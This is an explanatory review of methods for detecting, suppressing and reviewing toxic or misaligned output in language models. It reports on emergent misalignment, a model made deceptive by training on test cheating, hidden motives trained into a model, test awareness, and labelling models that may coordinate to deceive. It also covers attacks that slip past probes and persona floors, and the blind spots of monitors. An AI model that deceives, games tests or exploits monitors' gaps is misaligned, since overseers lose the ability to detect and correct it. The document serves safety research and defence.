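A single toxicity score can't distinguish a racist text from a text about racism if both activate the same feature. GAVEL, which Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, introduce, instead detects 23 narrower elements and combines them with logical rules. The rule for racism is

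create content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech)

An essay on the history of an ethnic festival would meet the first two conditions but not the third. The software can also show which elements triggered a flag and at which tokens. Developers can change a rule without retraining anything, as long as the new rule uses existing elements.

To train the detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues collected 300 short texts for each element and told the model to think about that element while revising them. A small recurrent network learned to recognise the elements from the outputs of the model's attention heads. At run time, the system records every element detected so far, usually over the whole conversation, and checks them against the rules.

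The tests of GAVEL on Mistral-7B covered nine kinds of misuse, including racist and anti-LGBTQ content, phishing and romance scams. For each kind, they also included harmless conversations on closely related topics. GAVEL's average false positive rate on these conversations rounded to zero, compared with 7% for an ordinary classifier trained on activations for each kind of misuse. GAVEL added less than 1% to the running time.

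GPT-4.1 wrote both these conversations and the training texts, which probably made the test easier. GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of 500 natural conversations from the UltraChat dataset. At that rate, about 5% of flags among the million responses above would be correct, even if GAVEL caught every toxic one. One possible reason for the false flags is that the elements don't have to occur together. A conversation could mention someone's ethnicity early on and include a threat in an unrelated story much later, and the racism rule would still apply. A shorter window would prevent this but might miss abuse that builds up slowly.

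### Where flags fail

Words that often occur in harmful text can also trigger flags on harmless text. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a message about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes. Removing the word "emergency" lowered the rating. A toxicity detector that flags any text with an active profanity feature would probably make the same mistake with a friendly joke, a quotation or a complaint about abuse. Rozenfeld and colleagues warn that detectors trained on hate-speech datasets can flag harmless discussion of ethnic cultures.

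Harmful text can also score too low. Humour or a harmless beginning sometimes lowered the high-stakes probe's score. For example, a request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. Toxicity features found with lists of swear words may also miss hateful text without slurs, though activations do seem to contain information about it. Using elements and rules generated by a language model, GAVEL detected an average of 94.5% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, most of which contain no slurs. That figure measures only recall, so it doesn't show how many harmless statements about the same groups the rules would flag.

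Detectors can also fail on text unlike their training data. The features that *Qwen-Scope* found in English worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Combining the best features from several layers helped most in the harder languages. Examples from the setting where a detector will be used also help, and McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probe with just 32.

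Deliberate evasion is harder to fix. When another model rewrote cyberattack requests as stories, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Longer conversations are more likely to be falsely flagged, even when the detector works equally well on every response. If each harmless response has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a conversation with 50 responses has a 39% chance of at least one. A developer who plans to interrupt conversations should measure false positives per conversation, as Alfano and colleagues did when they set their thresholds.

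## What human reviewers do with flagged features and flagged text

People can review either the features used to detect toxicity or the text those features flag. Reviewers of a feature decide whether it tracks toxicity and whether to suppress, monitor or discard it, while reviewers of flagged text decide what should happen to one message or reply. Developers need to review a feature only once for each set of weights, but flagged text keeps arriving for as long as the model is in use.

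### Reviewing a feature

A reviewer first reads texts on which the feature is active and works out what they have in common. They then compare this with the feature's label, a short description usually written by a language model. After that, they use the feature to steer the model it came from and read the results.

Goyal and colleagues used labels to narrow their candidates to between three and eight features per layer. They call this process labour-intensive and warn that it may overlook features for unclear or context-dependent toxicity. Checking labels also doesn't show which features are worth suppressing, because some of the features that passed this check reduced toxicity much more than others when used for steering.

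Reviewers should see texts that activate a feature weakly as well as texts that activate it strongly. A feature might respond strongly to slurs and weakly to any heated argument, and a rule that counts every activation above zero would then flag both. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a review tool that divides each feature's activations into four bands by strength and takes five examples from each.

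Reviewers can also test a label on new texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes methods that generate new examples from a label and check whether the feature activates on them. For a feature labelled "insults", a reviewer could try insults without swear words, friendly uses of swear words, and polite threats.

If the feature activates on abusive text, the developer can suppress it or, if steering has little effect, use it only for flagging. A feature that activates on texts with nothing in common isn't useful for either purpose.

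### How often labels mislead

Automatic labelling usually takes two steps. One language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a label, and another scores the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active. Nobody has a list of correct labels to check against, so the second step can miss an error made in the first. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels.

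To measure how often labels are wrong, Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers review some of the 16,384 SAE features in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, the researchers could see three labels from different language models, along with the labels' automatic scores. Each researcher spent about two hours on the task, at roughly a minute per judgement, and a classifier extended their judgements to the remaining features. By this estimate, only 45% to 51% of the features had accurate labels. In most other cases, the problem was the feature itself, which responded to texts with no common pattern.

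The estimate is rough because each researcher gave a final verdict on only 85 to 106 features. One author later reviewed 233 features more slowly, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers' verdicts agreed moderately well with this review, with an F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 averaged over five categories. The classifier's verdicts scored only 0.23 to 0.29, although the 233 features included many unusually hard cases.

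Automatic scores were a poor substitute for human judgement. Used alone, they accepted the labels of 58% of the features that had no common pattern and correctly identified only 10% of such features. The researchers and their classifiers identified 67% to 87% but also rejected more labels that were accurate.

Reviewers who look at one feature at a time cannot see some errors. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another responded to "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Each label described its own feature well, but neither showed this arbitrary gap. Similarly, a feature labelled "insults" could leave out one common insult because another feature responds to it instead. A developer who suppressed only the "insults" feature would miss that insult.

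Smaller studies give a better impression of labels:

- In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged whether the interpretations of 40 SAE features were plausible. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the features, and with the automatic score on 38 and 37 of the 40.
- In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used labels to predict whether features would be active on 30 passages. Their combined predictions were right 27 times, but the features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores.
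- In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and three human annotators made the same predictions 97.3% of the time for a sample of 30 features. This supports using a language model in place of human annotators for that test. It doesn't show that the labels were right, because the people and the model worked from the same labels.

None of these studies focused on toxicity. The medical result suggests that a high-scoring label can be very useful, while the DECODE results show why a developer shouldn't trust every label in a layer.

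### Slurs and discussion of slurs

A person who quotes an insult in order to object to it mentions the insult without using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that language software often misses this distinction and so censors counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful comments), and that teaching the software the distinction helped. One known type of false positive is a message from someone saying they deleted a comment that called a group dumb.

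That evidence concerns text classifiers, but Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that SAE features have the same problem. Their per-token steering altered some swear words in answers that only explained where the words came from, so the features must have responded when the words were mentioned as well as when they were used.

How much quoted or mentioned toxic language affects toxicity scores depends on the setting. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed quotations from a collection of counterspeech and replaced common slurs with "person". The measured toxicity hardly changed, so such mentions were too rare to affect the results. They would probably be more common in conversations with a chatbot for history students.

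A developer can still use a feature that responds to both, either to select text for a more careful check or as one condition in a rule like those in GAVEL. Suppressing the feature is riskier, because the model may then garble legitimate answers about offensive words.

### Reviewing flagged text

A reviewer can block a flagged text, warn the user or let the text pass. If the flag was wrong, the reviewer can also correct the label and send the case back as training data for the detector.

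A reviewer can record why a text is harmless, which a single toxicity score does not show. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, sorts uses of a slur by context, including counterspeech, quotation, discussion of the slur itself, sarcasm, and recollection of someone using it. If most false flags are quotations, for example, the developer knows which harmless examples to add. A few dozen may be enough, as they were for McKenzie and colleagues' probe.

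Flagged texts alone make a one-sided training set because they include the detector's false alarms but none of the toxic texts it missed. Retraining on them may reduce false flags without helping the detector find new kinds of abuse. Reviewers therefore need to read some unflagged text too, but picking it at random is inefficient. In the earlier example of a million responses, 1,000 of the 986,050 unflagged responses were toxic, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one toxic response. User complaints and texts that score just below the threshold are better places to look, and they can lead a reviewer to a new coded insult that no existing feature represents.

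Reading the 13,950 flagged responses in the same example at one minute each would take about 230 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work for one person. A service that produced a million responses every day would need about 29 people reading eight hours a day. The table compares this workload with the cascades described earlier.

| Setup | Flags to review | Hours at one minute each | Toxic responses among the flags |
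|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 13,950 | 233 | 4,000 (29%) |
| Detector and second check | 4,098 | 68 | 3,600 (88%) |
| Looser detector and second check | 6,763 | 113 | 4,275 (63%) |

Even with a short queue, human review is too slow to protect someone in a live conversation. A probe can stop a reply within a token or two, but by the time a reviewer reads a flagged reply, the user has usually read it too. Human review is better suited to appeals, decisions about suspending an account, and text that can wait before publication.

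### Why reviewers disagree

Two careful reviewers can reach opposite decisions about the same text. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) asked people inside and outside the groups targeted by certain slurs whether posts containing those slurs were hate speech. The annotators judged reclaimed language inconsistently. Using a slur with pride was more likely to change their decision about reporting a post, but the importance of group membership varied by slur. The study links these differences to each word's history and how far it has entered mainstream use.

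Dialect and identity make the decision harder. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) points out that whether a slur is harmful often depends on who is speaking, which a reviewer may have no way of knowing. Words also change meaning. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) gives the example of "queer", which activists reclaimed in the late 20th century and people now use both as an insult and to describe themselves. Toxicity scorers on online platforms treat it only as an insult, fixing its meaning to one time and culture.

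Majority voting can make this bias worse. Suppose ten people review a post containing a reclaimed slur. The two who belong to the group the slur targets consider the post harmless, but the other eight consider it toxic. The post becomes a "toxic" training example, and the detector learns the majority's view as fact. A developer could instead record the disagreement or send such posts to reviewers who know the dialect. Goyal and colleagues recommend human review partly so that annotators' biases don't lead to the removal of non-violent profanity, but this works only if the reviewers don't share those biases.

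Combining reviewers is more clearly useful for features than for text. In the DECODE study, each researcher paired with the classifier scored an F1 of 0.37 to 0.41 against the slower review, while all three researchers combined scored 0.62. Most of this gain came from reviewing more features by hand. Replacing the classifier's verdicts with human ones added a net 158 correct labels, compared with 9 from voting. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a second opinion only for borderline features. That advice may not suit flagged text, where a disagreement can reflect a real difference in how words affect people.

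Better decisions can also mean less privacy for users. To recognise a reclaimed slur, a reviewer may need to read more of a private conversation or find out the user's ethnicity or sexuality. The speaker's identity matters less when a model wrote the text, but the reviewer still has to know what the user asked for, since the same sentence could be an insult or a line from a requested play.

### Deferring to the flag

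Reviewers who see a machine's answer first may judge the evidence less independently. One of the three DECODE researchers read the labels before the example texts. For a feature labelled "missing", the researcher looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label, but later noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" fitted it. This researcher reversed two other verdicts in a similar way. The other two researchers read the examples first and did not have this problem.

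Three reversals by one person are limited evidence, but the precaution is easy to take. Software can hide a feature's label or a flagged text's score until the reviewer has made a first judgement. This is especially important when most flags are wrong, as in the example, where a reviewer who accepted all 13,950 flags would block 9,950 harmless responses.

### Harm to reviewers

Reading abuse all day can harm reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators in the United States, who said their work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The moderators had also seen violent images and videos, so the case doesn't show how much harm text alone would do.

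A second automatic check reduces the hours of review but makes each hour more unpleasant. In the table above, the share of toxic responses among those reviewed rises from 29% to 88%, so reviewers see far fewer harmless texts between abusive ones. They still read 3,600 toxic responses, only 10% fewer than without the check. A developer who wants to protect reviewers has to limit how much abuse each person reads, as well as the total number of flags. Automatically blocking the clearest cases would help, but some responses would be blocked by mistake without a reviewer seeing them.

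### Turning activations into sentences

A feature's label describes what the feature usually responds to, which may not explain what happened at one particular token. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic released in May 2026, generate a new description for each activation vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

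1. The verbalizer takes an activation vector h and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor takes only this description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors, as small as possible.

The idea is that a description must contain a lot of information about h if the reconstructor can recover h from it. In the NLAs tested on three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. But the objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on ordinary text summaries, which gets it to write normal prose.

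The descriptions often contain false statements about the text, and training the NLA for longer hardly changed their frequency. For a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Broad themes are more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA got the general subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements that recur at several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true.

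A reviewer can check a statement about the text by reading it, but statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to form hypotheses and then test them by other methods. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, including Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its reply, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. A reviewer could investigate unexplained insults in the same way and correct the training data instead of blocking one reply at a time.

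NLAs don't find the cause reliably. In a test described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor tried to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to flag conversations in which Claude seemed to recognise that it was being tested. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each conversation, and another model looked for signs of this awareness. Two problems they found would also affect toxicity flags:

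- The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. The mistake resembles flagging a discussion of slurs as abuse.
- In one test, the method flagged fewer conversations than the model's own written remarks did, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. Even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the awareness. A slur would be just as easy to miss. In a reply of 2,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has only a 2.5% chance of including any particular token.

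Running the NLA on every token would avoid the sampling problem, but it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. If each description were 300 tokens long, describing a 300-token reply would take 90,000 tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training. That much computation is easier to justify for a few flagged cases that a person is already investigating.

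### Monitors built on these tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text have become the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

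One reason Lindsey gives for inspecting activations is that models increasingly reason without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. This reason applies less to toxic language, which people and text classifiers can read in the output. Descriptions of activations are more likely to help reviewers work out why a model wrote something abusive than notice that it did.

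## How well each response prevents or detects harm

Most experiments so far tested one response at a time, on different models, prompts and scorers, so we can't tell from their results which response works best. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2025; conference version at ICLR 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers, from OpenAI, tried all three responses on one "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

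Like the earlier tests of preventative steering, the study is about emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one field to others. An answer counts as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. This covers much more than toxic language, since a polite plan for a fraud would count.

### Finding the feature among 2.1 million

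The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples each of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, or on insecure computer code. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank. The researchers then looked for features behind the change:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version without chat training.
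2. They ran the original and misaligned models on the same 44 questions, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at one fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
4. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Ten features stood out.

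The toxic persona feature ranked only tenth by increase in activation, but it had the strongest effect on misalignment. On web text, it activated most on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it activated on prompts telling the model to play a character without rules. When the researchers amplified it, GPT-4o answered like a comic villain. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

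A further test suggests why bad advice strengthens this feature. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o lowered the training loss on every bad-advice dataset and raised it on almost all good-advice datasets. The model can therefore fit bad advice better by activating the feature, even though the advice contains no villainous characters. Wang and colleagues suggest using this test to screen datasets before training.

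### Suppressing, retraining and flagging

The researchers used constant steering to suppress the feature in the misaligned models. This almost completely removed misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on bad legal advice, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). OpenAI compares steering to a "blunt instrument" because amplifying the feature enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short.

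Fine-tuning removed the insecure-code model's misalignment more thoroughly. After 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on good health advice left 0.5% misaligned. The paper gives the number of training samples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but both are far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the misalignment.

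The retrained models had not fully recovered. The model retrained on health advice still had a more active toxic persona feature than the original GPT-4o. It was also more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem after training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. The models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code data. The near-zero scores in the OpenAI study may therefore hold only for prompts unlike the bad training data.

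Mixing harmless data into the original training had the same weakness. With 20% insecure code in the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for Python. Developers should therefore also test a fine-tuned model on prompts that resemble its training data.

The OpenAI researchers used the feature mainly to flag misaligned models. In their main comparison, the increase in its activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. The feature also gave earlier warning than the behavioural test. When 5% of the training data was bad, it was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad.

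In another case, GPT-4o was trained on examples of cheating on programming tests. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature had become more active. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. For example, it confidently answered questions that required tools it did not have. The feature's increased activity was therefore a useful warning, even though researchers had found the feature while looking for a different kind of misbehaviour.

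The feature can also flag prompts that assign the model a rule-breaking character. Its highest activation separated these prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other attempts to get around the model's rules with an AUROC of 0.93. The study does not report recall or false positive rates for toxic replies in normal use, so this evidence better supports using the feature as a warning during development than as a content filter.

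Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it readily, and could compare the model before and after a short training run. However, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were also among the 100 that rose most when the researchers used only the fine-tuning data. Developers might therefore find such features before they have a test for the behaviour, but they would still need a test to show which features cause it.

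### Finding causes without a second model

Comparing two models can miss the features that matter, because the ones that change most need not cause the behaviour. In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, described a method that needs only the misaligned model. They collect pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt. For each feature, they estimate how much it contributed to an answer:

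δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation vector over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to a. The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability.

Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, so (a − ā)·d = 3, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2, so g·d = −0.2. Then δ = 0.6, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the answer less likely. An equally active feature that doesn't affect the loss scores zero. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every feature, whereas steering needs separate runs for each. The estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between a and ā.

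The researchers averaged δ over the prompt and subtracted the good answer's score from the bad answer's. With 35 pairs from a model trained on bad health advice, the top 100 features ranked by this method included more that could steer misalignment up or down than the top 100 ranked by change in activation. A developer could use the same method on a toxic model without a clean version for comparison.

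One "provocative" feature ranked first both for misalignment and for the separate problem of a model endorsing users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Suppressing it might help with both. But the web texts that activated it most were long political arguments, so suppressing or flagging it could also affect ordinary political writing.

### Restoring helpful features

Training on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, another follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The feature that fell most is most active at the marker that opens each of the model's replies, and it responds to explanatory, advice-giving text. Amplifying this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Amplifying some other features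 also reduced misalignment, but each made answers less coherent.

Suppressing these features in the original GPT-4o rarely caused much misalignment, whereas steering the toxic persona feature could either cause or reduce it. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic persona features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it. A developer whose suppression of a toxic feature isn't working well could try amplifying a protective one instead. This may make the model's style duller, because amplifying the assistant persona feature produced neutral, practical answers and suppressing it produced more whimsical ones.

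### Do the results carry over to other models?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Bad advice had made between 17% and 35% of these models' answers misaligned. Suppressing one Gemma 2 feature, for megalomaniac declarations, lowered this to about 1% whichever kind of advice had caused it. Amplifying protective features also worked, as these results for models trained on bad medical advice show:

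| Model | Feature amplified | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements about being an assistant | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

The features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best ones to suppress. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the strongest such feature failed to restore good behaviour across the three kinds of advice. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches the mechanism behind that model's misbehaviour. A developer should therefore choose a feature by testing suppression on the misbehaving model, rather than by testing which feature makes a well-behaved model misbehave.

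An earlier, simpler experiment was less successful. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes setting ten features to zero in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This substantially reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it, and the answers remained coherent.

### Blocking features during training

Developers who are about to fine-tune a model can also act on the features while training is under way. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared this approach with suppression after training in Llama-3.1-8B. They found 20 features that control misalignment and added a penalty to the training loss:

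L = L_task + λ Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

L_task is the usual loss, z is a feature's current activation, z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If z₀ is 2, the feature adds 9 to the sum when training raises z to 5 and nothing when z falls to 1. For protective features, the sign is reversed so that only a fall in activation adds to the sum.

The models had to learn to give bad advice in one field without becoming malicious elsewhere, which made the test demanding. Averaged over six kinds of training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. It also lowered performance on the intended task by about 4% and raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. At similar levels of task performance, it prevented more misalignment than steering the finished model. It also outperformed preventative steering, although that comparison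 comes from the new method's developers.

The protection weakened when training continued for several passes through the data. Misalignment returned even with strong penalties, and a new search in the same layer found other features that could control it. Blocking these as well kept misalignment lower. A toxicity feature could have substitutes too, so developers should repeat the search after a long training run.

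### Comparing the responses

These experiments don't show that any one response is best, partly because the responses act at different times and have different drawbacks. Automatic blocking and later human review both begin with a flag, but only blocking can protect the first reader, so the table lists them separately.

| | Fine-tuning or editing weights | Suppression during generation | Flag that blocks automatically | Flag for later human review |
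|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before release | At each token | During the reply or just after it | Hours or days later |
| Do readers see the harm first? | Only harm that training failed to prevent | Only harm that suppression failed to prevent | Not if the software holds text back until it has a score | Usually |
| Can the developer undo it? | Yes, with a copy of the old weights | Yes, by switching it off | Yes, by switching it off | The decision, but not the exposure |
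| Access needed | Permission to change the weights | Permission to change activations | Permission to read activations | The text and its flag |
| Running cost | None per reply | Small for a fixed direction; higher for an SAE or a search of examples | Very small for a probe; higher with a second check | Staff time |
| Typical failure | Toxicity returns after more training or on unusual prompts | Garbled text or lost abilities | Missed harm and blocked harmless text | Slow or inconsistent decisions |
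| After release of open weights | Stays in the weights, but others can train it away | Lost unless built into the weights | Lost unless each user installs it | Lost unless each user arranges it |

A probe needs little enough computation to check every token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

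When a model's weights are public, fine-tuning and permanent edits (including constant steering built into a layer's offset) are better choices because anyone who downloads the model gets them automatically. Conditional steering needs extra code that users could leave out. None of these measures stops a user who is determined and able to retrain the model. A company that offers a model only through its own servers keeps control of all four measures and can change a threshold in minutes if complaints rise.

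### Combining suppression with a monitor

The responses can also work together. In the earlier example, 5,000 of a million responses were toxic. Suppose that suppression halves this number, and a monitor then blocks 80% of the toxic responses that remain, before anyone reads them:

- Toxic responses after suppression: 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500
- Blocked by the monitor: 2,500 × 0.8 = 2,000
- Seen by readers: 2,500 − 2,000 = 500

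In general, if suppression prevents a share s of N toxic responses and the monitor has recall R, readers see

N(1 − s)(1 − R)

Suppression and the monitor together prevent 90% of the harm, compared with 50% for suppression alone and 80% for the monitor alone. If reviewers instead read the flagged responses the next day, users will already have seen all 2,500 toxic responses.

Suppression also makes the monitor's flags less reliable. With a 1% false positive rate, the 997,500 responses that are now harmless produce 9,975 false flags, almost as many as before. Correct flags fall by half, from 4,000 to 2,000, so the share of flags that are correct falls from 29% to 17%. If the software blocks every flagged response, it stops about five harmless ones for each toxic one. To get back to 29%, the developer would have to raise the threshold until the false positive rate halved to 0.5%, which would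 lower recall.

### Shared blind spots

The figure of 500 is correct only if the monitor catches 80% of the toxic responses that remain after suppression. That is too optimistic if the monitor and suppression use the same feature, because they will tend to miss the same cases. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 toxic responses contain open insults, and the other 1,000 contain politely worded abuse, such as threats or demeaning stereotypes. Suppression based on a profanity feature prevents 2,500 of the open insults and none of the polite abuse, which leaves 1,500 responses with open insults and 1,000 with polite abuse. The next table compares three monitors, each with 80% recall on the original 5,000.

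| What the monitor catches | Toxic responses blocked | Toxic responses seen | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of both kinds | 2,000 | 500 | 17% |
| Every open insult, no polite abuse | 1,500 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 75% of open insults, all polite abuse | 2,125 | 375 | 18% |

In the second row, readers would see the same 1,000 toxic responses without suppression, because the monitor would have blocked every open insult anyway. Suppression still helps 2,500 users, who receive a harmless answer instead of a blocked one.

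When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code and answers written by people, some of the resulting models gave misaligned and slightly incoherent replies even though the toxic persona feature was not very active. They think something other than emergent misalignment caused these replies. A monitor based on this feature could miss them, and suppressing the feature would probably do little to prevent them.

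A direction can also confuse harmless text with harmful text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a model's usual replies from replies in which it plays another character. To keep the model in its usual role, the researchers raise the activation h along this direction v whenever it falls below a floor τ:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, the formula adds 3v when h·v is 2 and changes nothing when h·v is 7. Applying the formula in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores. The attacks originally succeeded at least 65% of the time in the models tested, so about a quarter or more would still have worked.

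Activation along the same direction can also warn of harmful replies. The further one reply was from the assistant's usual role, the more likely the next was to be harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even though both were about equally far from that role. A monitor using only this direction would therefore score them about the same, and the floor would affect them about equally.

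The errors can affect whole languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested Qwen3-32B in 31 languages using a floor set on English text. The average ordinary reply was above this floor only in English. In the other 30 languages, the floor would change ordinary replies, and a monitor with the same threshold would tend to flag them. Average replies fell furthest below the floor in languages with little text on the web. The English direction carried over better than the floor. Using it to steer the model towards the assistant's role reduced harmful answers in nine languages nearly as much as using each language's own direction. A developer could therefore start by setting a separate threshold for each language.

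Comparing two monitors' outputs won't reveal every error they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that errors that are consistent with one another produce no contradiction. To catch these errors, developers need examples whose correct labels come from another source, such as human reviewers.

How to combine two monitors depends on which errors they don't share. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that flagging a text when either monitor responds helps if they miss different harmful texts. If they instead raise false alarms on different harmless texts, it helps to require both to respond. A profanity feature and a classifier trained on polite threats would suit the first rule. The cascades described earlier are closer to the second rule.

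### How one response affects another

Suppression can interfere with a monitor that reads the same direction. In the earlier example, steering with α = 6 lowered a token's reading from 4 to −2, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 would no longer flag it. The developer can correct for constant steering by lowering the threshold by 6, but ablation makes every reading zero, so no threshold can separate the tokens that should be flagged from the rest.

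The monitor should therefore read the activations before suppression changes them. If suppression acts in several layers, the monitor should read them before the first of those layers. Another option is to run the finished reply through an unmodified copy of the model, which requires an extra pass and delays the reply.

Fine-tuning can weaken a monitor too. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, DPO with pairs chosen by a text classifier lowered the share of toxic replies from Gemma-3-1B from 23% to 11%. Afterward, toxicity probes not used in this training had an AUROC of 0.866, and newly trained ones had only 0.770. After ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, both kinds scored about 0.96. The new probes may have done worse after DPO because the model wrote too few toxic replies for them to learn from. The results come from a single training run and 100 test prompts, so the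 figures are uncertain. Training a model directly against a monitor can also make the monitor less informative, although this did not happen in the study's DPO runs.

A developer who plans to use all three responses should fine-tune first, then find the feature again in the new weights and choose the suppression strength. They should set the monitor's threshold last, because fine-tuning and suppression both change how much toxic text remains and how strongly it activates the feature.

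Suppression can also hide a problem from reviewers, who see only text written with suppression on. If a later update makes the model more toxic, the feature may activate more strongly before replies become more toxic, as in the OpenAI experiments with 5% bad data. Recording the feature's activation before suppression would let the developer notice the change and look for its cause.

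## How toxicity is scored and what the scores miss

A lower toxicity score may mean that a model's text is less toxic, or only that it contains less of what the automatic scorer can detect.

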